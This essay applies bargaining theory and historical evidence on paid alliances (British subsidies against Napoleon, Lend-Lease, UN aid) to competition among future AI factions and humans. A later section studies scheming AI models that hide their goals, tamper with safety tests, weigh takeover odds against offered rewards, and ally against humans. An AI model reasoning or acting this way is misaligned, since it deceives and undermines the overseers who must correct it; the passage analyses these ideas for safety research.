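*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and finds a significant risk that one of them will attack before a rival succeeds. The risk depends partly on how suddenly the leader's power would grow, because a slow rise leaves more time to adjust the terms of a deal.

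In the third situation, the payment itself is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Chips could create the same problem for AI factions, since a rival that accepts them in exchange for peace can use them to prepare an attack. Powell (2006) argues that all three situations share the same basic mechanism. In each, one side may soon be in a much better position to demand more than the deal gave it.

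An alliance can fail in this way too. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 45, 35 and 20, and A promises C half of the prize for its help against B. If they win and A takes over B's strength, A has 80 points to C's 20, so it no longer needs C and has no reason to pay. Even if B's strength disappears, A is more than twice as strong as C. To stop A from holding more than half of the total, C would have to take over at least 30 of B's 35 points. C might do better to demand its money in advance, or to help A just enough to win the prize without destroying B.

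### When binding promises fail

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that enforceable promises may not solve everything. In its model, each player makes a public, binding announcement of what it will pay the others for each possible combination of actions, and then everyone acts. The players know everything about the game.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma about a shared project. Each of two players can contribute at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. Both are better off if both contribute than if neither does, but each does better still by leaving the work to the other. An obvious remedy is for each to promise to pay the other player 2 for contributing, which removes the temptation to hold back.

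However, if B makes that promise, A can do better with a different promise, offering B 1.1 for every contribution that either player makes, including A's own. The table shows what A and B receive in each case.

| Who contributes | No promises | Each promises 2 | A changes its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only A | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only B | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
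| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last column, A does better by not contributing, whatever B does. B then contributes, because 0.1 is better than nothing. A has raised its payoff from 2 to 2.9 by giving itself a reason not to contribute. B could do the same to A, so the pair of fair promises is not an equilibrium. If only one player could make promises, it could get almost 3. The two players can't both get that much, because they can share at most 4. Jackson and Wilkie prove that no equilibrium of this game reliably leads both to contribute.

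The failure depends on the payoffs. Binding promises can support cooperation if each player gets 3 when both contribute and 1 when both refuse, while a player who cheats a contributor gets 4 and leaves the contributor with 0. How players make their offers may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie expected that taking turns would make little difference, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers allow more efficient outcomes, in a certain sense, than simultaneous ones.

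Promises of payment work much better with three or more players. Suppose A promises to pay a large sum M to each of the others if it breaks an agreement. With only two players, B can cancel this penalty by promising to pay M back. With three, B would have to pay A 2M to cancel it and would receive only M, so A's commitment stands. Jackson and Wilkie show that the players can then support any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. This is a limited point in favour of money in a multipolar world, because the other players can still cancel one player's penalty if they all act together. The result also assumes that someone enforces the promises, as a court does for companies or a programmer can for language models in an experiment.

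### Making a payment hold

Instalments reduce what either side can gain by cheating at any one time. Suppose C provides help worth s to A in each period, and A pays w afterwards. If C stops helping for good after one missed payment, A will keep paying as long as

w ≤ δs,

where δ is the chance that the relationship continues for another period. With s = 10 and a 90 percent chance of continuing, A will pay up to 9. If A expects to win soon and the chance falls to 20 percent, it will pay no more than 2, and C will leave if its costs are higher than that. Instalments therefore require a long relationship with no known end, because neither side has a reason to honour the last one.

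They also require help that comes in small pieces. Fearon notes that a dispute over strategic territory can lead to war only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a jump in one side's military chances. A threshold can create such a jump. If C hands over its strength to A one point at a time, A reaches 50 after five points and can win alone after the sixth. A then has no use for C's remaining 14 points, so C should collect its full price before it hands over the sixth.

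Escrow deals with the risk that A won't pay at the end. A gives the money to a third party, which passes it to C once C has done its part. Jackson and Wilkie find that adding a third player with no stake in the game can make a good outcome possible for the other two, and they expect institutions such as bonding agents to appear where simple promises fail. The escrow holder must be able to tell whether C did what it promised, which is easier if C promised to deliver chips than if it promised to fight hard. The holder must also value its future business more than the money it is holding, and be safe from both parties. In the $20 trillion example, B could surrender for $2 trillion if a third power kept the money out of A's reach, but this isn't possible in a world with only A and B.

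A hostage is something valuable that one side puts in the other's hands and loses if it cheats. For example, A might place some of its data centres on C's territory. If A would save 40 by breaking its promise, the data centres must be worth more than 40 to A. They should be worth much less to C, because otherwise C may prefer to keep them and accuse A of cheating. A copy of an AI system would usually make a poor hostage, because the faction that gave it up could keep another copy. Hardware is harder to replace. If AI systems could read each other's code and check that a promise was sincere, they might need fewer hostages.

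A rising faction can also give away some of its new strength. In Fearon's interpretation of the old European practice of compensation, a state that gained territory let others gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. The faction must be able to hand over power that it can't easily take back. Territory sometimes met that condition, but a licence to use someone else's AI model wouldn't if the owner could cancel it.

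Third-party enforcement covers the widest range of deals, but it needs an enforcer that can hurt whoever cheats. An enforcer strong enough to overrule every faction would make the world unipolar, and the factions would then depend on its goodwill. The factions could instead enforce deals on one another. While A has 45 points of strength and B and C together have 55, B and C can punish A for cheating either of them, if each is willing to accept losses to help the other. Once A reaches 55, it no longer needs to buy their support, and they can no longer make it pay what it already owes them.

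## What did subsidies to allies achieve in past wars?

For centuries, European rulers paid one another subsidies to fight, with no court to enforce the deals. *Subsidies, diplomacy, and state formation in Europe, 1494–1789* (Norrhem and Thomson, 2020) defines a subsidy as money that one sovereign pays another for military and political aid, usually under a formal treaty. The record suggests that subsidies could put more soldiers in the field when an ally already had a reason to fight. They were much less effective at giving an ally a reason to fight, or at keeping it in a war after a heavy defeat.

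### Britain against France, 1793–1815

Britain fought revolutionary France and then Napoleon for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. It had money and a strong navy, but only about 16 million people against 30 million in France, according to the encyclopedia article *United Kingdom in the Napoleonic Wars*. So it paid the continental powers to supply soldiers.

The standard history of these payments is John Sherwig's *Guineas and Gunpowder* (1969). A 2014 review of the book gives the total as £66 million over a quarter of a century, which was modest beside the cost of Britain's own navy and army. Military History Now's *Of Blood and Treasure* (2023) puts the number of recipients at around 30 and the whole cost of the wars at £1.6 billion. On those figures, subsidies to allies made up about 4 percent of the spending, though Britain also sent them large quantities of weapons and supplies.

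Britain could afford this because it was unusually good at raising money. Before the war its citizens paid nearly £18 million a year in taxes. O'Brien (2007) calculates in *The Triumph and Denouement of the British Fiscal State* that the main wartime taxes brought in another £542 million by 1815, including £156 million from the country's first income tax. The subsidies came to about 12 percent of that extra revenue. Antipa and Chamley (2017) report in *Monetary and Fiscal Policy in England during the French Wars (1793-1821)* that taxes covered 60 percent of the additional cost of the wars. The government borrowed most of the rest.

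The early payments went badly. In April 1794 Britain and the Dutch Republic agreed to pay Prussia for about 62,000 men. Britain wanted them in the Netherlands, but they stayed near the Rhine while Prussia focused on Poland, where it was fighting an uprising and hoped to gain land. Britain stopped paying that autumn, and in April 1795 Prussia made peace with France. *Payments to allies amounted to 14 per cent of British government revenue* (Isegoria, 2025) quotes the historian Andrew Roberts, who writes that the prime minister, William Pitt, was often deeply disappointed with his investments in allies. Other potential allies, who had received no such offer, also resented the Prussian deal.

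Britain went on to support six more coalitions.

| Years | Main continental partners | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1793–97 | Austria, Prussia | Prussia made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia | Russia pulled out, and Austria made peace in 1801 |
| 1805 | Austria, Russia | Napoleon won at Austerlitz, and Austria made peace within weeks |
| 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia | Both made peace at Tilsit |
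| 1809 | Austria | Austria made peace after losing at Wagram |
| 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria | Napoleon abdicated |
| 1815 | Russia, Prussia, Austria | Napoleon lost at Waterloo |

For the 1805 campaign, Britain promised Russia £1.25 million for every 100,000 men it fielded, or £12.50 a man. Unlike a lump sum, a rate per soldier lets the payer offer every ally the same terms, which avoids the resentment of 1794, and owe less if fewer soldiers turn up. Britain also promised to pay in gold guineas, although the Bank of England had stopped exchanging its notes for gold in 1797 and British citizens had to use paper. A foreign ally could insist on money that it could spend anywhere.

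Russia and Austria did send armies in 1805, but Napoleon beat them at Austerlitz that December. Britain could have offered Austria more money to keep fighting, but Austria had lost its capital and much of its army, and Napoleon was offering peace. In 1807 Russia changed sides, allying with Napoleon at Tilsit and declaring war on Britain a few months later.

The coalition of 1813 succeeded after Napoleon lost most of his army in his 1812 invasion of Russia, a defeat Britain had not paid for. Russia pursued him westwards, Prussia joined the war against him, and in June 1813 Britain promised both of them subsidies. Austria joined in August. That year British money helped pay for as many as 450,000 soldiers. In March 1814 Britain promised the three powers £5 million for the year, each of the four agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field, and all promised not to make a separate peace.

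Britain had also offered generous terms in 1805, so the main change was in the allies' prospects of winning. The money still mattered, because years of war had left all three governments short of cash. Without the subsidies, they would probably have fielded smaller armies or settled with Napoleon sooner.

Even that may overstate what subsidies achieved. In a chapter of Norrhem and Thomson's volume, Peter Wilson argues that historians, including Sherwig, have confused subsidised armies with hired ones. A ruler who hired foreign regiments paid their wages and directed where they fought. William III of England, for example, hired 7,000 Danes in 1689. They made up 15 percent of his army at the Battle of the Boyne the next year and served him until 1697. A subsidy only helped with an ally's costs, and the ally kept command of its troops. This allowed Prussia to take British money in 1794 and leave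 its army where Britain didn't want it.

### French money and Swedish soldiers

France faced a similar problem with Sweden, an ally that was far poorer and just as hard to control. In mid-1630 Sweden sent an army into Germany to support the Lutherans against the Holy Roman Emperor. France was Catholic, but the emperor was its rival too. Under the Treaty of Bärwalde, in January 1631, France promised Sweden 400,000 riksdaler a year for five years in return for Sweden keeping 30,000 infantry and 6,000 cavalry in Germany. The subsidy was about 11 riksdaler per soldier per year.

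Sweden had therefore started fighting half a year before the treaty, though France had already promised it money. In another chapter of the same volume, Svante Norrhem calls that promise vital. He cites an estimate that French and Dutch subsidies, together with cheap Russian grain, covered 45 percent of the cost of the war in 1631. By 1632 French subsidies covered only about 15 percent. Sweden had to raise the rest from taxes, loans and the territory its armies occupied.

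France had trouble checking that it got the soldiers it paid for. A 1672 treaty offered Sweden 400,000 riksdaler a year in peacetime and 600,000 in wartime for keeping 16,000 soldiers in Germany. That February, Sten Bielke, one of the Swedish king's councillors, had already remarked that Sweden might not need to keep the promised number in Bremen, since France could not check. Sweden did keep fewer soldiers there than it had promised. In 1680 the council nevertheless discussed how to get France to pay the money still owed under the treaty.

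Sweden spent at least 30 percent of its French subsidies on purposes outside the treaty, according to accounts for 1675 to 1677. Almost 9 percent went to the royal court, mostly for goods from Paris for the king's coronation. France complained occasionally and sometimes paid late, but it kept Sweden as an ally. Norrhem suggests that this tolerance was partly deliberate, because France wanted a strong ally in northern Europe and benefited from better Swedish ships and fortresses even if the treaty didn't cover them. If so, France was paying to maintain the alliance as much as to fund an army, and strict auditing could have damaged that alliance.

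### Lend-Lease

Aid is harder to divert to other uses when it comes as goods instead of money. The largest example is Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied allies in the Second World War. Congress approved it in March 1941, when Britain was running out of gold and dollars to buy American equipment. By the end of the war the United States had provided about $50 billion in weapons, food, fuel and other supplies, including roughly $31 billion to Britain and its empire and $11 billion to the Soviet Union. The recipients repaid only a small part of the total in cash.

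Sending goods also helped in ways that money could not. The Soviet Union needed trucks quickly, but Germany had overrun much of its industry, and the remaining factories were busy making tanks and guns. Extra roubles would not have produced more trucks. The United States sent around 400,000 trucks and jeeps, which helped the Red Army advance and keep itself supplied.

Like the British subsidies, Lend-Lease went to countries that were already fighting. Britain had been at war for 18 months when it began, and the Soviet Union joined the programme only after Germany had invaded it. Most of the American supplies to the Soviet Union arrived after its victory at Stalingrad. Lend-Lease probably shortened the war, but it can't explain why the Soviet Union resisted in the first place. It also didn't have to persuade a defeated ally to stay in the war. Austria could lose to Napoleon and still get acceptable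 peace terms, but Hitler intended to destroy the Soviet state, which gave the Soviet Union a stronger reason to keep fighting than any subsidy could.

### Paying for coalitions since 1945

States continued to pay allies after the world wars. *Buying Allies* (Henke, 2019) uses archives and interviews to examine seven military operations, including the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In each, the states that cared most about the operation paid others to take part. Some payments covered deployment costs, such as transport, equipment and soldiers' allowances. Others were political favours unrelated to those costs, such as debt relief or a trade agreement.

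Henke sorts the recipients into three groups: willing states that could not afford to take part, states whose help the payer considered critical, and opportunists who saw a chance to bargain. In the Korean War, Colombia was clearly a willing state. Its president, a passionate anticommunist, offered a frigate but could not afford to send ground troops. Once the United States agreed to cover costs, Colombia sent 1,068 soldiers, at a cost of $500,000 a month. South Africa, by contrast, already had forces in Korea when it threatened to withdraw them unless it got new jets. The United States sold it aircraft for $5,447 each that normally cost $58,000.

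Foreign soldiers often cost a country less than its own. During the Vietnam War, an American soldier cost the United States about $13,000 a year, while its subsidies for a South Korean soldier were between $5,000 and $7,800. But those figures leave out political favours, which are harder to price, and how well the soldiers fought. Henke notes that a payer can't watch everything its partners do in the field, and can hardly punish them for avoiding risks if it has no replacements.

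American offers of aid helped win Turkey's cooperation against Iraq in 1991 but failed to win passage for American troops in 2003. For the Gulf War of 1991, the United States offered Turkey $8.3 billion in direct aid, along with military equipment, free oil from the Gulf states and better trade terms for its textiles. Turkey joined the sanctions on Iraq and let the coalition use its bases. In 2003, the United States wanted to move about 60,000 troops through Turkey into northern Iraq. It offered a choice between a $4 billion grant and a $34 billion loan at half the market rate, along with military aid, oil and trade concessions. The Turkish parliament voted against the plan, though Turkey later negotiated a smaller role in return for loans.

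These cases show that payment is common, but not how often it works. Henke chose some of the most prominent coalitions of the period to illustrate a pattern, and all of them went ahead, so failed attempts to buy a coalition would not appear. Both sides also like to keep their deals secret, so Henke warns that the conclusions on recent wars are more tentative.

### Aid and votes on the Security Council

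Votes are easier to count than deals between armies. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members and ten temporary ones, who serve for two years and can't run again immediately. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to test whether the United States pays for support. They followed developing countries from 1946 to 2001 and compared each country's aid while it was on the council with its aid at other times. In simplified form, they estimated

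ln(aid) = b × (on the council) + country effect + year effect + regional trends.

The country effect removes lasting differences, such as one country always being closer to Washington than another. The estimate of b was 0.466, so a seat raised American aid by 59 percent (e^0.466 ≈ 1.59). This average is fairly imprecise, but the pattern across years is more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker divided the years into three groups by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the council. In the quietest years, a seat brought essentially no extra aid. In the busiest, it raised aid by nearly 170 percent, or about 110 percent after they adjusted for national income, which also shrank the sample.

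Aid was no higher in the year before a country's election to the council, rose once it was elected, and fell back soon after it left. This timing counts against the idea that aid rose because a seat drew attention to a poor country's needs, or because the country was becoming more influential anyway. Countries also campaign for seats years in advance, so they can't arrange to be on the council when a crisis breaks out.

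In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) added voting records for 2,530 UN Security Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. Temporary members received extra money only when they supported the American position. Friendly countries tended to get it directly from the United States. Less friendly countries tended to get it through the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, where American voters were less likely to notice.

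An ally that adds little strength can still command a price if the payer needs to look widely supported. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation, based on a measure related to the Shapley value, that gives each temporary member of the UN Security Council less than 0.2 percent of the voting power. A payer who cared only about passing resolutions would therefore seldom need any particular temporary member's vote. But Dreher and colleagues cite evidence that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. The Truman administration also wanted to show broad support in Korea, so it sought to have as many countries as possible represented there to answer Soviet propaganda.

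### Payers choose whom to pay

All of this evidence has the same weakness. Payers don't hand out money at random, so comparing paid and unpaid allies can be badly misleading.

Suppose there are ten possible allies, and five of them would fight without payment. The payer gives money to those five and to one that is undecided. All six fight, and the four unpaid ones do not. The payments added one ally, although comparing the two groups would suggest they added six. The money may also have enlarged the other five armies, but a count of who fought would not show that.

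Selection effects can also make money look useless. Britain most needed allies when France was strongest, which was also when those allies were most likely to lose. A payer may also offer the most to the least willing partners, as the United States did with Turkey in 2003. Comparing offers with their results would then suggest that larger payments work worse.

Kuziemko and Werker avoid much of this problem, because chance decides who is on the council in an important year. But their method shows only that a valuable vote attracts money, not that the money changed the vote. Even the link that Dreher and colleagues found could arise if the United States was rewarding countries that already agreed with it. Cases where a state refused to act until it had an offer are better evidence that payment changed what the state did. Colombia's ground troops are one example, and Ethiopia also made its contribution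 in Korea conditional on American equipment for its divisions at home.

### From states to AI factions

The evidence comes entirely from human governments, so any lesson for AI factions is an inference. It depends on whether the conditions that made subsidies useful would also hold among AI systems.

Britain was rich but short of soldiers, and it could not increase its population in time for a war. An AI system can copy itself in minutes if it has somewhere to run, so it would more likely be short of chips, electricity or legal permission. It may not need an ally to get these. Renting a data centre is more like William III hiring Danish troops, because whoever pays also decides what the machines do. Subsidies like Britain's would matter when a potential ally has something it won't rent out, such as control of a territory or its willingness to resist a common rival.

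Britain's partners also had men they could not afford to equip and feed. The nearest parallel is a faction with idle chips because it can't pay for power. With money, it could use them at once. A faction that already uses all its chips fully would have to divert them from other work, so its help would cost more and add less to the total.

A buyer of computing might be able to check delivery more easily than France could, because it can measure how much it receives. A partner's effort would still be hard to verify. A partner that promised to help defend against a rival's cyberattacks could keep its best systems for itself, much as Prussia kept its army near the Rhine.

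Repeated dealing is the condition most in doubt for AI systems. Britain could try again after losing one coalition after another, partly because the sea and its navy protected it from invasion. Its allies also survived their defeats. Austria made peace with France four times between 1797 and 1809, and each time it kept a government and enough of an army to return. The winner of a conflict between AI factions might take the loser's chips and delete its copies. A faction that paid an ally could not count on having the same partner for the next war, and without a barrier like the English Channel, it might not survive either.

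## What could AI systems buy from human groups?

Prussia and Austria had armies to sell, but an AI faction with its own drones and cyberweapons might not want a human army. At least at first, it would still need other things that people and their institutions control, such as physical labour, a place to run its computers, legal standing, information and political support. Some of these are much easier to buy with cash than others, and automation would make some cheaper faster than others.

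### What people have to sell

Physical labour is the simplest case, because money is enough to get it. An AI faction that needs someone to lay cable or replace a pump can hire a contractor at the going rate, and the contractor may never learn who the customer is. The cost of using a machine for the same job caps the wage. That cap will probably fall faster in some trades than in others, since a robot that stacks boxes doesn't reduce what a plumber can charge to find a leak in an old building. Once robots can build and repair other robots, the cap could fall in most trades at once.

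Hosting an AI system takes land, a building, a power supply and permission. The owner of a site will usually accept cash, but the neighbours may refuse any offer. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that American voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Developers can't legally pay people for their votes, so they have to offer the town benefits such as tax revenue or cheaper electricity. A faction can offer less if it can build elsewhere. Automation gives it more places to build, because a data centre that needs no human staff can be in a desert, at sea or perhaps in orbit.

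AI systems cannot own property or sign contracts in their own name. Corporations can, although they aren't conscious either, as Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out. Unless the law gives AI systems the same rights, as Salib and Goldstein want, an AI faction would have to pay a person or company to act for it. Cash works here too, but the intermediary would legally own whatever it held for the faction and could keep it, so the faction would also have to pay for the intermediary's loyalty. A change in the law would lower this price, though better robots wouldn't, and it might be enough for a single country to let AI systems hold bank accounts.

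People have long sold secrets, and AI systems could pay them for knowledge that no database contains, such as how a factory really runs or what a rival faction has been asking for. But the buyer can't judge a secret before hearing it, and the seller can sell it again to the other side. Sensors and access to records make most human knowledge less valuable, since a faction that already reads a company's email has little to learn from its employees. Knowledge of a rival's plans may keep its value longest, because the rival is trying to hide them.

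Political support is the hardest of the five to buy with cash. A government can grant permits, change property law or protect one faction from another, but officials who sell such favours risk prison. Governments may also want other things more than money. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, those bidding for governments' support offer technology and compute. A government that came to depend on an AI faction for its tax revenue or its defence could hardly refuse that faction anything, so the faction would get support for very little money. Until then, the legal way to turn cash into political support is to spend it on elections.

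### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies, their staff and their investors used money to seek political support in the American congressional elections of November 2026. Humans gave the money and decided how to use it, so the case can't show how an AI faction would behave. It does give some idea of what money can achieve when AI interests compete for political support.

Most of the spending went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats. The Leading the Future network, which wanted light regulation and a single national standard for AI, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it another $25 million.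 The rival Public First network wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company ruled out spending its gifts on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

By Gage's narrower count, groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups in favour of regulation spent $44.4 million. The table shows some of the races they tried to influence.

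| Race | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
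| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

In New York and Florida, where the networks fought each other directly, the one that spent more lost. The industry may not have gained much even from its victory in New York. Bores, who lost, had co-written the state's AI safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

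Overall win rates look far more impressive because many donors prefer to back likely winners, just as subsidies look more effective when they go to allies who were already willing. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had already won their primaries. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated safe races from competitive ones for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Its candidates won all 74 safe races but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

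Election results can also overstate a group's influence. Two groups hostile to the industry's influence, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 11 candidates in the general election, and all 11 lost. But most of them were Republicans, and Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from that of a Democratic wave that flipped more than 40 House seats. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes AI's effect on the congressional results as unclear. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living.

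Experiments are better evidence of how campaign money affects votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 of them and estimated that contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate. Campaigns did better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party. It was therefore reasonable for the AI networks to put most of their money into primaries.

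The evidence on whether donations influence policy is mixed. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. Around three quarters found either no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. Donations do seem to buy access to policymakers. In a 2016 experiment with 191 congressional offices, Kalla and Broockman found that senior policymakers were three to four times as likely to make time for a group of constituents if they knew its members were donors.

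Money can also influence legislators who never receive any. A large war chest threatens anyone who opposes its owner, and the owner doesn't have to spend it as long as legislators believe the threat. White thinks much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from fear of their spending. But a public defeat makes the threat less believable. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's money less after its losses, and thinks strict AI legislation has become more likely.

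Threats also attract opponents. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that the investor Jacob Eliosoff began donating because he feared that Leading the Future would scare candidates into silence. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's own staff revolted. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the industry's support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". An AI faction that paid for political support would have to expect at least as much hostility if voters found out, and it would need human donors to act for it.

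### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Money could also go from people to AI systems. A misaligned model may hide its real goals and wait for a chance to act on them, which researchers call scheming. Its developer can try to retrain or control it, but some researchers suggest also offering it a reward, such as money or compute to use as it likes. In return, the model would do something the developer can check, unlike a promise not to kill anyone, which seems impossible to verify. Transformer's examples of checkable actions include handing over proof that it has tampered with its own safety tests and reporting another copy's misbehaviour.

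These offers should appeal most to weak systems. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris argue in *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) that a scheming model which can't yet take over has no good options. If it waits, its developer will probably replace it with a model that has different goals. A simple calculation shows how its strength affects the price. Suppose a successful takeover would give the system everything and a failed one nothing, and that it values resources in proportion to their amount. Let p be its chance of success, s the share of all resources that humans offer it, and q the chance, in its own estimate, that they will pay. It prefers the deal if

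q × s > p.

A system with a 2 percent chance of success (p) that sees a 50 percent chance of humans keeping their promise (q) would accept any share above 4 percent. If its chance of success were 60 percent, it would turn down even an offer of everything, because it would have only a 50 percent chance of receiving it. Better security lowers p and a record of keeping promises raises q, so both reduce the share humans must offer. A dominant system, with p close to 1, has almost nothing to gain from any deal.

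The calculation also suggests that small rewards won't tempt a system with unlimited ambitions. If everything it could seize were worth $500 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of success would be worth $500 million. A few thousand dollars would be enough only if the system wanted something modest or had practically no chance of success. In a multipolar world, a rival AI faction could also pay the system to stay hidden, and the developer would then have to outbid that faction.

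Trust may be an even bigger problem than price. Developers often test models in invented situations without telling them, so a model could mistake a genuine offer for another test. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that developers have a particular incentive to trick a model into revealing that it is misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have therefore proposed that developers adopt formal honesty policies. Developers would mark real offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate models they had deceived for safety tests. Models would have no reason to trust the tag if they found out that a developer had ever misused it.

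Property and contract rights would let a model keep what it earned. Pan thinks they would make deals easier to enforce over time but doesn't consider them strictly necessary. It is unclear who the AI party to a deal would be, since an agreement with one copy of a model, in one conversation, may not bind other copies.

There is little experimental evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. In some versions they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering to let the model take its objection to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models. A chance to be heard may have been enough, or the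 model's training may have taught it to respond well to polite offers.

Rewards could also backfire. A developer that paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming would give its models a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. Salib also notes that a model may lose more than it gains by confessing, because its developer will probably modify it or decide not to release it. A fair price would have to make up for that loss.

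### Would AI factions keep buying from humans?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that coalitions could also let humans keep some influence, even if most superintelligent systems were misaligned. The game with strengths of 45, 35 and 20 only partly supports this hope. If the weakest faction is human, it is still a useful ally, but the two AI factions can also win together without it.

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), Thane Ruthenis expects AI systems to ally against humans even if their goals conflict. He finds it plausible that superintelligent systems could build trust by reading each other's code, but he doesn't think they would need to. He points out that rival colonial powers hated each other and still cooperated to enslave native peoples. In his view, this happened because the powerful negotiate much faster and more often with one another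 than with the weak, so the resulting deals tend to suit the powerful.

He illustrates this with a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. A member of the tribe offers to show one nation where the natural resources are and help it trap the other, in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation seriously considers it. But before its next meeting with the tribe, the nation meets its rival many times and hints at the offer to win small points in other negotiations. The rival works out the plan and makes a better offer, perhaps including trade concessions that the tribe could never match. The two nations then divide the land.

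A commenter on the post replied that AI systems would not all be equally misaligned. Those that partly shared human values would have a reason to ally around humanity's interests, and the fully misaligned systems would then form a rival alliance. The commenter compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. This seems right if there are enough partly aligned systems, but Ruthenis is writing about a world where developers have failed to solve alignment, and such a world may have few of them.

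Slowness may be less of a handicap than Ruthenis suggests, because people could send AI systems to negotiate for them if they had some they could trust. The tribe was selling the location of resources, which the colonisers could have found themselves in time, but not every human offer would have this weakness. A group that runs a power grid or chip factory has a stronger position if AI factions need its cooperation every day and force would wreck the plant, though only until the factions can run the plant themselves.

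Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AI systems. People who supply one faction with something it can't replace give its rivals a reason to attack them, so the suppliers have to charge enough to cover the cost of their own defense.

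## How far does money decide who gets compute and energy?

Every AI faction needs what data centres, chip factories and power plants produce, and today their owners mostly sell it. Money therefore strongly influences who gets compute. It has less influence over who gets electricity, because the wait for a grid connection often matters more than the price. Money can fail completely when a government forbids a sale or a supplier wants the chips for itself.

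### Sharing a fixed supply by price

Suppose a supplier has 100 units of compute to auction and can't produce more this year. Each of four factions needs a certain number of units and bids its whole budget for them. The supplier accepts the highest bids first until the units run out. In a uniform-price auction every winner pays the same price, which here is the lowest winning bid.

| Faction | Units needed | Budget | Bid per unit | Units won |
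|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $400 | $10 | 40 |
| B | 30 | $240 | $8 | 30 |
| C | 30 | $180 | $6 | 30 |
| D | 30 | $150 | $5 | 0 |

A, B and C take all 100 units, so the price is $6 and D gets nothing. If D's budget doubles to $300, it can bid $10. A and D then take 70 units between them, B takes the other 30, and the price rises to B's bid of $8.

| | D has $150 | D has $300 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 units for $240 | 40 units for $320 |
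| B | 30 units for $180 | 30 units for $240 |
| C | 30 units for $180 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | 30 units for $240 |
| Supplier's income | $600 | $800 |

C loses its compute although its own budget hasn't changed, and A and B pay a third more for what they had before. If all four budgets had doubled, the price would have doubled to $12 and the same three factions would have won. When supply is fixed, a faction's influence depends on how much money it has relative to the others. Bids also depend on wealth as well as need, so D may have had the best use for the compute even when it was being outbid.

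The supplier gains the most from D's new money, so it might even provide the money itself. D needs only $90 more to bid $8 and win its 30 units. If the supplier lent D that $90 and was never repaid, it would still be $110 better off than before, because the loan raises the price for everyone.

### How developers buy compute

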